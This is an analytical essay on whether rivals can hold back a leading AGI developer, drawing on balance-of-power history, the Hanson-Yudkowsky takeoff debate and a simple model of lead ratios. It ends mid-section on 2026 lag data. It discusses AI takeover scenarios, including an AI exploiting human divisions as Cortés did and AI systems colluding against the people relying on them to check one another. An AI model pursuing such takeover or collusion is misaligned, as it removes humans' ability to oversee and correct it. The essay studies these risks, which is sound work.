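# Can rivals acting together hold back a leading AI developer? Balance of power and arms races on the way to AGI

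## The argument and what must be true for it to work

The balance of power, one of the oldest ideas in international relations, is a distribution of power in which no state can dominate all the others combined. Balance-of-power theorists predict that states will tend to preserve it, because when one state grows too strong, the others fear for their safety and join forces against it. European coalitions fought Louis XIV and Napoleon for this reason, but Rome's rivals failed to stop its expansion.

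Some people who think about advanced AI expect balance-of-power logic to restrain whoever gets ahead in building it. In their scenario, one developer pulls ahead of its rivals, which are each weaker than the leader but stronger combined. The rivals notice while this is still true, act together to hold the leader back, and use the time to catch up. After that, nobody can dictate terms to everyone else. The argument is attractive because it doesn't require the leader to be good, or even careful, as long as its rivals look after their own interests.

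### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for keeping such systems safe, adds that it must cope with domains new to it. The leader is the state, company or AI system with the greatest AI capability. A follower is any actor behind the leader that is still developing advanced AI or could join others in doing so. The lead is the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. Followers balance when they act against the leader by building up their own strength or allying with one another.

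The followers want to prevent the leader from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to let it dominate everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2018) defines it more precisely: an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when it has an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. This demanding standard favours the followers, because a single move that the leader cannot counter, such as a nuclear retaliatory strike, is enough to deny it the advantage.

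An actor that gains and uses such an advantage becomes what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-maker at the top of the world order. A federated world government with its own army would also be a singleton, so a singleton need not be a tyrant or come out of a race. The alternative is a multipolar world, in which several actors hold comparable power. In Takahashi's account, a multipolar world is always at some risk of becoming a singleton, because the treaties or politics that hold it in place can change. The followers therefore have to keep balancing against the leader.

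How much time rivals have depends on the speed of the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. In a slow (or "soft") takeoff, AI systems surpass people gradually enough that people can keep intervening. In a fast (or "hard") takeoff, as Sotala and Yampolskiy use the term, an AGI takes effective control of the world within a few years or less. Other writers set the limit at months. The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI.

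### From 2008 to 2014

The argument over whether one project could outpace the rest of the world took shape in a blog exchange in late 2008, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Robin Hanson, an economist, opened with an imaginary firm called UberTool, which builds tools that help improve one another and keeps the improvements to itself. Its costs eventually fall so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that such a firm had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

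Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to use better computer tools to build better computer tools. In 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, so a closed team cannot get far ahead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thought Engelbart's loop of self-improvement was too weak, and that an AI able to rewrite itself would have a strong one. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected something lightning-fast.

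In the exchange, Hanson listed what determines how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap widens if winning once makes it easier to win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It narrows if competitors need inputs from each other, if information leaks so that others can copy the best, or if society steps in to stop a few from winning too much. Hanson noted that the gains from farming and industry had gone to many winners, and attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily.

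Yudkowsky answered with three possible "tech landscapes". If the landscape is smooth, nobody dominates, even when nobody shares technology. If it is fairly steep, one participant pulls ahead by compound interest unless the participants share. If it contains cliffs, or if progress is hard to share, then even when participants cooperate up to some date, one of them makes the next discovery and can take over the world. He placed AI in this third category. Sharing therefore changes the outcome only in the fairly steep case. But the scheme leaves out interference. Followers who can slow the leader down can still influence the outcome when a cliff lies ahead, provided they act before the leader reaches it.

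Hanson also objected to framing technological competition as total war. He wrote that anybody can frame any big technology this way, and that the framing is self-fulfilling because a group that expects war stops trading and sharing. Firms that expect peace let themselves depend on one another, and that dependence restrains them.

Carl Shulman, who had contributed to the exchange, considered the question for states rather than firms. Several authors had called for regulation to slow AI down, and critics had replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat it, as it had defeated attempts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman 2009) described ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons in this respect. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) extended the comparison. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960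 and 1964, with gaps of three to eight years between them. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American project, and Britain had formally taken part in it. Without this access, the early gaps might well have been longer.

America's four-year monopoly on nuclear weapons did not give it control of the world. Shulman and Armstrong argue that an intelligence explosion would be different because technology would advance much faster while the leader was ahead. A rival a few months behind could have weapons that were many technological generations behind, and a gap that large is far more likely than a one-generation lead to let the leader safely disarm a nuclear-armed opponent. The argument depends on a large speed-up in progress. In a 2014 chapter, Bostrom called the outcome that the followers fear a "decisive strategic advantage", which is now the standard term.

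### States, companies and AI systems

Over these six years, the leader under discussion was sometimes a firm, sometimes a state and sometimes a self-improving AI system, so a result about one may not apply to another.

The balance-of-power theorists were writing about states. A state answers to no higher authority, commands an army and may lose everything if a rival conquers it. It also has power that does not depend on AI. Shulman and Armstrong point out that states slightly behind can use older weapons, including nuclear ones, to deter or defend against a rival with an edge in drone warfare.

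Because companies are subject to governments, a follower company cannot threaten the leader with force, and competition law may forbid it to agree with other followers on how to hold the leader back. It can still hire away the leader's staff, copy its products and lobby for rules that restrain it. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and finds that neither is meaningfully regulated. The two races could merge if a government nationalised the leading company. In a remark that Hanson quoted in 2008, Shulman predicted that any American or Chinese president who understood the issues would probably nationalise a firm with a commanding lead. The company's lead would then immediately become the state's, so other countries could infer very little about their own safety from an even balance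 among one country's companies.

The original theory fits AI systems even less well. OpenAI's founders relied on a version of it in 2015, when they argued that many AIs controlled by many people would keep a bad one in check. But people can copy AI systems, and Sotala and Yampolskiy think it plausible that systems of similar design would coordinate better than humans do. They also describe a community of AGIs that trade with one another, improve together and leave humans behind. In that scenario, people lose out even though no AGI dominates the others and the balance of power among them holds.

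### The seven conditions

The argument works only if six conditions all hold, plus a seventh where AI systems do the balancing. If the six were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, all six would hold together only about 26 per cent of the time. That figure is only an illustration, because the conditions are not independent. Early warning, for instance, makes it easier for rivals to combine. A leader that rivals fail to check may still not dominate them, as Yudkowsky distinguished between having the option of becoming a singleton and taking it.

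1. The lead is limited. Takahashi gives a reason to expect that a small one is harmless. Many problems of prediction grow so quickly with the number of variables that extra computing power generally brings only logarithmic gains, so an actor slightly better at foreseeing its opponents' moves still cannot fend off every attack. He also gives a reason for worry. Competitors need time to catch up after one of them gets lucky, and a leader that turns a temporary edge into a decisive one within that time makes it permanent. The number of months matters less, then, than what the leader can do in them. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* allows that superintelligence might arrive as a wonder weapon that overrides cyber defences and disables enemy command systems, but cautions that the comparison with the atomic bomb may exaggerate how immediate the effects would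 be.

2. The followers together outweigh the leader. A short lead does not guarantee this, since a leader only a few months ahead may own more computing power than everyone else. Hanson suggested measuring weight by total capacity to do things, something like economic product. If the world contains some ten orders of magnitude of humans, a system that can take it over must be roughly that much bigger than one human, and bigger again if other capable machines already exist. Military weight may follow a different scale. The contributors to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. If it did the latter, weak followers would count for more.

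3. The followers see the lead in time. In a takeoff that lasted two years, Hanson observed, an AI that became visible after one might leave the world a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard-of. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large specialised equipment, whereas AI research, as Shulman and Armstrong put it in 2011, needs only skilled researchers and computing hardware. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer that cutting-edge research tends to require major investments, which outsiders might detect. The leader may not know either: *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* makes the point that developers have little idea what a model can do before, during or for some while after its training. Whatever time remains after the discovery has to cover both reaching agreement and waiting for the countermeasures to bite.

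4. The followers combine. Each of them would rather leave the cost of opposing the leader to the others, which students of alliances call buck-passing. Some may side with the leader in return for a share of the gains, which they call bandwagoning. Pooling technology also takes trust. As Yudkowsky put it, a developer that published its methods would have to trust that none of its partners was holding back a trick that let its own systems run ten times as fast. The suspicion that gives followers a reason to oppose the leader gives them a reason to suspect one another too.

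5. They can slow the leader without a war. James Miller, an economist whose work Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise, suggests that the nation losing a race to AGI might launch a nuclear first strike even if retaliation would kill most of its own population. Punishment that comes late is no substitute for early pressure. Shulman and Armstrong note that states can punish a breach of a nuclear treaty after the fact, while a covert intelligence explosion could leave the violator strong enough to shrug off sanctions.

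6. Catching up does not itself cause the disaster. An accident with advanced AI could threaten everyone, while the benefits of being first would go mostly to the winner, so each competitor has a reason to trade safety for speed. *Racing to the Precipice*, a formal model of such a race, came out as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute. Its abstract, which MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) reprinted in announcing the paper, states that extra teams and extra enmity between them can increase the danger. This sits badly with the rest of the argument. More followers make a heavier counterweight, and they may also make a more reckless race.

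7. If the balancers are AI systems, they keep to the side of the people who rely on them. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has discussed a network of AGIs that would watch the world, police other AGIs and prevent any of them from suddenly obtaining excessive power. The danger is collusion, meaning cooperation among AI systems against the interests of the people who count on them to check one another. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that humans and narrow AI could not restrain powerful AGIs for long, so that enforcement would need AGIs which already conform to human values. Anyone who hoped that competition between AI systems would make it unnecessary to solve that problem has to solve it first, at least for the police.

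## How often coalitions have stopped a dominant power

Between 1500 and 1945 there were five serious attempts to dominate Europe, by the Habsburgs, Louis XIV's France, Napoleon's France, and Germany in each of the world wars. A coalition fought each attempt, and all five failed. People who expect a balance of power to restrain a leader usually have this record in mind. But five cases from one continent are a small sample, and in other parts of the world the dominant power often won. The European coalitions were also less reliable than their record suggests, since several broke up long before the leader was beaten.

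### Louis XIV, 1667–1713

Louis XIV invaded the Spanish Netherlands in 1667. England, the Dutch Republic and Sweden formed an alliance against him within a year, and he settled for part of what he had taken. He then broke up the alliance by paying Charles II of England, under the secret Treaty of Dover (1670), to join him in attacking the Dutch, and by buying Sweden's support. When French troops invaded the Republic in 1672, the Dutch had very little outside help and saved themselves by flooding their countryside.

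The invasion frightened Spain, the Holy Roman Emperor and several German princes into joining the war against France in 1673 and 1674. The English Parliament refused to keep funding the war, so Charles had to make peace. But the allies did not win. They signed separate treaties in 1678 and 1679, and France kept Franche-Comté and a string of frontier towns. Louis then seized Strasbourg in 1681 and Luxembourg in 1684, while the Ottomans kept the emperor busy in the east.

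The odds shifted against Louis in 1688, when William of Orange, who led the Dutch state and had organised resistance to him since 1672, invaded England and took its throne. Louis could no longer set the two sea powers, England and the Dutch, against each other. The Grand Alliance of 1689 united them with the emperor, and Spain and Savoy joined later. The allies fought France to a near draw. In 1696 Louis got Savoy to leave the alliance by handing back a fortress, and a general peace followed a year later.

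The alliance formed again in 1701, after Louis's grandson inherited the Spanish empire. Bavaria sided with France, Sweden had its own war with Russia, and Savoy started on the French side before switching in 1703. After a decade of fighting the allies were winning, but then they divided over Spain. In 1711 their candidate for the Spanish throne unexpectedly became emperor, so a complete victory would have created a huge new Habsburg empire. A new British ministry opened secret talks with France, and in 1712 it ordered its general to avoid battle. The Treaty of Utrecht (1713) left Louis's grandson in Spain on condition that the French and Spanish crowns never merged.

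It took 46 years, four wars and several different coalitions to contain Louis XIV. His rivals stopped fighting as soon as they had reduced his power enough, as balance-of-power theory predicts. Their cooperation did not require them to like one another, and it ended once the danger had passed.

### Napoleon

The coalitions against France began before Napoleon took power. *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing* (Whiteneck, 2001) traces them to November 1792, when the revolutionaries declared themselves the liberators of other peoples and moved to open the river Scheldt to trade, in breach of earlier treaties. Britain then built a coalition around Austria and Prussia, which were already fighting France. Historians usually count seven coalitions.

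| Years | Main members | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1792–97 | Austria, Prussia, Britain, Spain, the Dutch Republic | Prussia and Spain made peace in 1795, Austria in 1797; Spain became France's ally |
| 1798–1802 | Britain, Austria, Russia, the Ottoman Empire | Russia withdrew; Austria made peace in 1801, Britain in 1802 |
| 1805 | Britain, Austria, Russia, Sweden | Prussia stayed out; Austria made peace after the battle of Austerlitz |
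| 1806–07 | Prussia, Russia, Britain | Austria stayed out; Prussia collapsed; Russia changed sides |
| 1809 | Austria, Britain | Prussia stayed out and Russia was France's ally; Austria lost again |
| 1813–14 | Russia, Prussia, Britain, Austria, Sweden | Napoleon abdicated |
| 1815 | Much the same powers | Napoleon returned and lost at Waterloo |

Napoleon was good at facing his enemies one or two at a time. He kept Prussia out of the war of 1805 and rewarded it with Hanover, a possession of the British king. Within months he was offering Hanover back to Britain, and Prussia went to war with only distant Russian support. At Tilsit in 1807 he won over Tsar Alexander, partly by leaving him free to act against Sweden. By 1812 Austria and Prussia were supplying troops for the French invasion of Russia.

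Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812 ruined him. The political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui points out in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) that allies provided half of the 600,000 men he mobilised for it. Once he had lost his army, those allies could leave him, and they still had enough strength of their own to fight him. Prussia changed sides early in 1813 and Austria in August.

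British money helped hold this last coalition together, as it had helped start most of the others. In the Treaty of Chaumont of March 1814, the four main allies also promised to make no separate peace and to keep 150,000 men each in the field. By then they had learned that they could not rely on a separate peace with Napoleon. Whiteneck adds that Britain was an acceptable leader because it did not threaten the territory of the continental states. He also suggests that when states are unsure who will win, they prefer the strongest available coalition to one that is just big enough. If he is right, states are most reluctant to join a coalition when it needs them most, and join readily once it looks likely to win.

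Scholars disagree about whether any of this vindicates the theory. Rosecrance and Lo (1996), in *Balancing, Stability, and War*, argue that Napoleon threatened the international system as much as the Soviet Union did between 1945 and 1989, but that states balanced against the Soviet Union and not against him. According to Whiteneck, they find the failure to balance against Napoleon puzzling because Britain, Russia and the other threatened states had far more resources than France, and the military technology of the time favoured defenders.

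Whiteneck replies that a state which joins France after losing to it has not freely chosen to side with the stronger party. European states look like opportunists in any single year, but over the whole period from 1792 to 1815 they kept returning to the British side. This is better evidence that the followers wanted to resist France than that they were able to. Prussia may have wanted to resist in 1808 but could not, so a theory about what followers want is little help in predicting whether they will succeed.

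John Vasquez, another critic of balance-of-power theory, holds that overexpansion rather than balancing defeated Napoleon. Hui objects that anyone who wants to rule everybody must sooner or later attack neutrals and allies as well, so that ambition carries a risk of overreaching. Still, the final coalition formed only after Napoleon had destroyed his own army, and nobody knows how long the other powers would have waited if he had kept it at home.

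### Land powers and sea powers

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, tested the theory on five centuries of great-power alliances rather than on individual case histories, which are easy to pick selectively. They examined whether a greater concentration of power in the leading state led to more and larger coalitions against it, treating the European continent and the global maritime system separately.

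Great powers frequently allied against the leader in Europe, but did so much less often in the global system. Contrary to balance-of-power theory, coalitions against the leading sea power were fewer and smaller the more dominant it was. Great powers allied with it more often than against it.

The blog post *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010) reprints at length Levy and Thompson's explanation of why other states find a leading sea power less threatening than a land power. A large army can cross a border, seize land, depose a government and impose a new social order, while a navy mostly protects trade. The leading sea power is usually also the leading economy, and it wants access to markets more than it wants its neighbours' territory. Other states may resent its terms of trade, but they fear invasion more. They may also want its help against a neighbouring land power,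 a place in its trading system, or a share of the spoils when it wins a war. Levy and Thompson therefore don't find it surprising that no coalition formed against the United States after the Cold War.

Napoleon's defeat also fits this pattern. The weaker continental powers pooled their strength against his army, the strongest in Europe, but they were also funded by Britain, a rich country with the world's strongest navy. Napoleon could not reach Britain across the sea.

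The test measures only whether coalitions formed, and the Napoleonic table shows that a coalition can form without winning. The test also leaves out cases where the threat of a coalition was enough. In earlier work that Hui quotes, Levy observed that some ambitious states hold back because they expect a coalition to block them. These states fight no war and no coalition forms against them, so the historical record may understate how much balancing achieves.

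### Outside modern Europe: Qin

In 2007 William Wohlforth, Richard Little, Stuart Kaufman and six colleagues published studies of eight international systems covering more than 2,000 years, including ancient India and the Mediterranean that Rome conquered. They found no general tendency towards balance. The blog post *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, written after a review of four books on the subject, also concludes that the strong versions of the theory cannot survive the evidence. It argues that a weak version can, but only if it stops predicting that the pressure on states to balance will produce balanced systems.

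Ancient China is the most instructive of the failures, because for more than three centuries its states held back rising powers much as Europe's did. Hui dates the system from 656 BC, when an alliance led by Qi checked the expansion of Chu. Jin checked Chu again in 632 BC. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506 BC, then overreached and fell to a neighbour. Wei attacked Zhao in the 350s and Han in the 340s, and Qi intervened and defeated Wei. Qi then tried to dominate the system itself, and an alliance crushed it in 284 BC.

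Qin had been a weak state on the western edge. From 356 BC its rulers copied the reforms of earlier powers and carried them further. They replaced nobles with officials chosen on merit and extended the administration down to individual households. They gave land to every registered man, taxed almost everything he produced above subsistence, and conscripted him. Qin had started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers before these reforms, and it started 51 of 95 between 356 and 221 BC.

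Diplomats from the threatened states promoted a strategy called *hezong*, an alliance of the weaker states against the strongest, but it rarely worked. Qin fought 51 wars of expansion and won 47 of them. Other states allied in response only eight times. Qin defeated or dissolved five of those alliances, and the other three beat it, but not decisively enough to stop its rise.

The six other powers were partly to blame. They wanted territory too, and they attacked one another in 27 of the 95 wars. Qin often struck while two of them were fighting. It was also hard to see that Qin was the main danger. Qi was the leading power from 341 BC, and Qin drew level only in 288 BC. Qin even joined the others in balancing against Qi. By the time Qi had fallen and Qin was the obvious threat, most of the other powers were already badly weakened.

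Qin countered the alliances against it (*hezong*) with *lianheng*, a policy of dividing its opponents by bribery and deceit. In 312 BC it faced an alliance of Qi and Chu, the two strongest states of the time. Qin's king offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about a third of a mile) to abandon Qi. Chu accepted, but Qin handed over only six *li*. The king of Chu was furious and attacked Qin without help from Qi. He lost badly and gave up 600 *li* of his own land.

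Zhao might still have stopped Qin, since it had reformed its army and created an independent cavalry in 307 BC. But Zhao used this strength to expand elsewhere, and in 279 BC it agreed to a peace that Qin wanted so it could attack Chu. Qin attacked Zhao itself in 262 BC but could not defeat it in two years of fighting. Qin then bribed officials at the Zhao court to have Zhao's commander dismissed, and won a crushing victory in 260 BC.

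By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory in the system, and Hui estimates that the other six states together could no longer match it. She cautions that this did not settle the outcome, because ten years later an alliance under a single Wei general drove Qin back to the Yellow River. Qin then paid officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king dismissed him, the alliance dissolved, and no effective alliance followed. Qin began its final conquests in 236 BC and defeated its last rival in 221 BC.

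The other states had all adopted parts of Qin's reform programme earlier, but they did not copy it in full while they could. A state is least able to reform when it is in decline and most needs to. Qin made recovery harder still by killing defeated soldiers en masse. The philosopher Han Fei, who lived during the last decades of the rivalry, thought that neither submitting to Qin nor helping one another could save the weaker states, because those that submitted lost their land piece by piece and those that kept rescuing their neighbours wore out their armies.

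Five states sought domination before Qin, one of them in two different eras, and all of these bids failed. Qin then succeeded and ended the system. A balance of power has to hold every time, because one successful bid is enough to end it. If each bid independently had a six-in-seven chance of failing, the chance that five would all fail would be slightly less than even.

Hui also uses the comparison to question the European record. For most of the period from 1495 to 1815, European rulers hired mercenaries, paid for them with ruinous loans, and sold public offices to raise cash. They could win battles but could not hold or exploit what they conquered. On her account, the European balance survived partly because the leading powers were weak. Revolutionary France was the exception. It introduced conscription, direct rule and national taxation, and came very close to succeeding. Treating the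 failure of all five European bids for dominance as the normal rate may therefore give rivals credit for failures caused by the leading powers' own incompetence.

### The Spanish conquest of Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed on the Mexican coast in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The Aztec empire ruled millions of people but had made many enemies. The most important was Tlaxcala, an independent state that the empire had surrounded and cut off from trade. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés, failed to destroy him, and then joined him. In November he entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, and took the emperor Moctezuma hostage.

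The next summer the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out and killed hundreds of them. The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala. Aztec envoys offered the Tlaxcalans an alliance against the Spaniards. One commander wanted to accept, but the ruling lords refused because they knew the Aztecs as enemies and thought they could get more from Cortés. Smallpox then reached Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, and killed the new emperor and a large part of the population. In 1521 fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies besieged the city, which fell in August. Tlaxcala received privileges for its help but still became part of the Spanish empire.

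In a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses Cortés's conquest of Mexico to argue that an AI system might take over a large part of the world from a small base. Cortés had a tiny share of the world's resources, only moderately better technology and little knowledge of the country, but he could exploit the divisions he found there. On this view, an AI system would need to be useful to one side in an existing conflict, rather than stronger than everyone else combined.

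One objection is that disease did much of the damage, and an AI system might not have similar luck. Kokotajlo's third case, the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean, partly answers this, because the peoples there already lived with the same diseases. A second objection is that ships brought Cortés men, horses and gunpowder from the Spanish world throughout the war. His allies also did most of the fighting and had their own aims, so one could equally describe the siege as a local coalition overthrowing the region's dominant power with Spanish help.

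There is also a selection problem, because people remember Cortés for winning. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with some 300 men, and four of them survived. Cortés's case shows that a small newcomer can win this way, but it is little evidence of how often that happens. It also exposes a weakness in the idea of balancing. The Tlaxcalans acted as the theory predicts by combining against the strongest power they knew, but they misjudged which power was the greater threat.

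### Why coalitions fail

One cause is buck-passing. In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990), Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder argued that when several great powers face a threat, their behaviour depends on whether they think attackers or defenders have the advantage. In 1914 leaders believed in a quick offensive, so each state felt it had to rush to its ally's aid or lose it, and they dragged one another into war. In the 1930s leaders remembered the trenches and believed defence was strong. Britain, France and the Soviet Union each held back, expecting the others to absorb Germany's first blow, and France fell in six weeks. Rivals are therefore most tempted to pass the buck when the front line looks safe, and they can be badly wrong about that.

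States may also bandwagon, which means joining the stronger side. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objects that Kenneth Waltz's version of balance-of-power theory considers only states that want to keep what they have. Some states want more, as Italy did when it joined the Second World War on Germany's side in June 1940, while France was collapsing. Each state that joins makes the leader look more likely to win, which attracts others.

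Fear of a neighbour, like greed, can keep a state from opposing a dominant power. *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems* (Frendem, 2016) argues that a state faces threats from both the potential hegemon and hostile neighbours, whereas most theories consider only one threat. Opposing the hegemon uses up soldiers and money, and it lets a hostile neighbour ally with the hegemon. Siding with the hegemon protects a state from that neighbour but makes domination more likely. Frendem expects states to balance when doing so leaves them safe from their neighbours, and to bandwagon when their neighbours are the more pressing danger. Tlaxcala is an extreme example of a state that put the threat from its neighbours first, and the Chinese states that kept fighting one another while Qin grew did the same in their own way.

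Governments may also see a threat clearly and still be unable to act. In *Unanswered Threats* (2006), Schweller traced this to domestic politics. Leaders cannot ask for the taxes and soldiers that balancing requires if the elite disagrees about who the enemy is, or if the leaders fear their own population. France in the 1930s is the standard case, because the left and right feared each other too much to agree on a policy towards Germany. England had a similar split in the 1670s, between a king in French pay and a Parliament that distrusted him, and while it lasted Louis XIV did not have to defeat England.

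Qin benefited most from its rivals' slowness to recognize it as a threat. Hui contrasts Qin with revolutionary France, whose innovations were so new and dramatic that they alarmed everyone immediately. Qin invented very little. It did what other states had already done, but more thoroughly, and for decades it claimed that it only wanted to regain its old place among the great powers.

Finally, the lead may be too large. *Unrest Assured* (2011) recalls that in the 1990s most observers expected American dominance to be brief. Charles Krauthammer wrote of a "unipolar moment", and Waltz predicted that other great powers would soon restore the balance. In *World Out of Balance* (2008), Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth explained why no such coalition had appeared. They argued that balancing theory describes what happens while a state is *rising* towards dominance. Past a certain point, opposing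 it becomes prohibitively difficult, the coalition needed is too large to organise, and whoever moves first draws the leader's full attention.

*The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* disputes this. It calls the case for an American exemption weak and argues that defenders of American primacy confuse the absence of a new balance of power with the absence of attempts to create one. Writing in 2016, Frendem saw the world returning to several great powers, with China growing especially quickly. Both sides may be right about different periods. No military coalition formed against the United States, but China narrowed the gap through its own growth. This took decades, during which the United States did not try to prevent it.

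### Threat and near-equality

The behaviour of sea powers fits an older amendment to the theory. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt proposed that states balance against threat rather than power. How threatening a state appears depends on its total resources, its proximity, its ability to attack, and what others think it intends. This explains why western Europe allied with the United States against the weaker Soviet Union after 1945. It also implies that a strong leader can avoid opposition by appearing distant and harmless. Hui is sceptical of the distinction between threat and power. If strong states tend to exploit their strength when they can, power is already a threat, and a follower that waits for signs of hostile intent may wait too long.

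Power transition theory casts doubt on whether followers should want equality at all. A. F. K. Organski, who proposed it in 1958, argued that a clearly dominant state keeps the peace, because weaker states don't dare to attack and the leader has no need to. War becomes likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the leader, and the usual example is Germany before 1914. Critics often point out that the United States overtook Britain without a war between them, which proponents of the theory attribute to American satisfaction with the existing order.

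William Moul combined the two theories and tested the result on the European great powers between 1815 and 1939. He kept the balance theorists' point that nobody can measure power precisely, and Organski's conclusion that parity encourages war. He proposed that great powers fight as they approach parity, provided nothing separates them geographically. When two states are nearly equal, uncertainty about their power lets each believe it would win.

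If Organski or Moul is right, a plan for followers to hold a leader back until they catch up is most dangerous just as it is succeeding. A balance may still be worth having, because domination could last longer than a war, but reaching one would not guarantee safety.

### What carries over to AI

Little of this history depends on the weapons of the time. A leading AI developer can divide its rivals as Qin did, and it has better things to offer them than a strip of land. It can sell access to its systems, share profits or promise protection, and it can withdraw any of these later. The king of Chu made the mistake of giving up his ally before he had received the land Qin had promised.

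An AI company that sells services around the world resembles a trading power much more than an army on the border, and its customers benefit from its lead. If Levy and Thompson's pattern for sea powers holds, many followers would rather be its partners than its opponents, and a bigger lead would make partnership more attractive. That could change if the leader's systems began to threaten other states' weapons or governments directly. The leader might then resemble an invading army, but the followers would already depend on it.

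A leading AI developer might also escape notice as Qin did, by steadily improving known methods, if its rivals are watching for one dramatic invention. They could also focus on the wrong rival, as the Chinese states focused on Qi.

Geography helped the European coalitions in ways that do not transfer to AI. The Channel protected Britain, which financed the coalitions, and distance and winter destroyed Napoleon's army in Russia. Hui doubts that geography explains the whole difference between Europe and China, since the Chinese states also had mountains and great rivers. But conquerors everywhere faced the loss-of-strength gradient, which means that a state's power weakens as it acts farther from home. Hui notes that modern administration and communications have already flattened this gradient. Software flattens it further because it runs as well on another continent as at home.

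The followers also had time to recover from defeat. Austria made peace with France after losing in 1797, 1801, 1805 and 1809, and could still field a large army in 1813. Prussia rebuilt its army after its collapse, borrowing from the French model. They could fail and try again because the leader's advantage grew slowly between attempts, and because France needed allies and so did not destroy the states it defeated. The coalitions against Napoleon needed 23 years, and those against Louis XIV needed twice as long. If an AI leader's advantage compounds over months, the followers may get only one attempt, and first coalitions against a rising power have a poor record.

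## Measuring the lead and how fast it grows

Whether an AI leader's rivals get a second chance to hold it back, as Napoleon's did, depends on how fast the leader's advantage grows. A four-month lead can be easy or impossible for rivals to close, depending on how far AI advances in that time.

### From months to a ratio

If AI capability doubles every *d* months and the followers reach each level of capability *L* months after the leader, the leader is L/d doublings ahead and so 2^(L/d) times as capable as each of them. This ratio stays constant however long the race lasts.

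If the leader is four months ahead (L = 4) and capability doubles every four months (d = 4), the leader is twice as capable as each of three equal followers. Together, the followers outweigh the leader by 3 to 2 if their efforts add up fully. If they lose half their strength in pooling it, the leader outweighs them by 2 to 1.5. At this doubling time, the followers stay ahead until the lead reaches 6.3 months if they pool without loss, or 2.3 months if they lose half.

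The result changes if the growth rate itself rises, as it would if better AI systems made AI research faster. In a simple formula for such growth, capability is proportional to 1/τ, where τ is the number of months left before the leader's runaway point, when the formula gives infinite capability. Chips, electricity and the time that experiments take would slow any real system before then, but the formula is still useful for describing growth before that point. Each doubling takes half as long as the last. When the leader has τ months left, followers four months behind have τ + 4, so the leader's capability is (τ + 4)/τ times theirs, a ratio that rises without limit as τ approaches zero.

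| Months left (τ) | Time to the leader's next doubling | Leader's capability relative to each follower | Three followers, no loss (3) | Three followers, half lost (1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 months | 1.25 | ahead | ahead |
| 8 | 4 months | 1.5 | ahead | level |
| 4 | 2 months | 2 | ahead | behind |
| 2 | 1 month | 3 | level | behind |
| 1 | 2 weeks | 5 | behind | behind |

The three followers lose their joint superiority two months before the runaway point, or eight months before it if pooling loses half their combined capability. Eight months before that point, capability is taking four months to double, as in the steady example, but the leader is only 1.5 times as capable as each follower instead of twice, so the runaway race would look safer judged by that ratio. Someone who knows only the lead and the current doubling time cannot tell which kind of growth is under way.

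Recruiting more followers barely helps. If they pool without loss, going from three followers to six moves the crossover from two months before the runaway point to 0.8 months before it. Cutting the pooling loss helps far more. For three followers, reducing it from a half to a quarter moves the crossover from eight months before the runaway point to about three. Followers also have to act well before the crossover. If a countermeasure takes six months to work, three followers who pool perfectly must start it eight months before the runaway point.

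The weakest assumption in this illustration is that capability adds up like money. Followers who combine their chips before training can train a larger model than any of them could alone, but three finished models of equal quality don't combine into one better model. If finding a particular software flaw takes a model as good as the leader's, three weaker ones running side by side may never find it. The followers also know mostly the same things, so their pooled knowledge is less than the sum of what each knows. Nobody has measured how much capability a coalition of AI developers would lose in pooling, so "half" is only a guess.

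### Lags and turnover in 2026

Most published estimates of the lag compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models that stay on their developers' servers. The best open models come mainly from Chinese companies, so these estimates also give a rough idea of how far China is behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. Its October 2025 estimate was three months.

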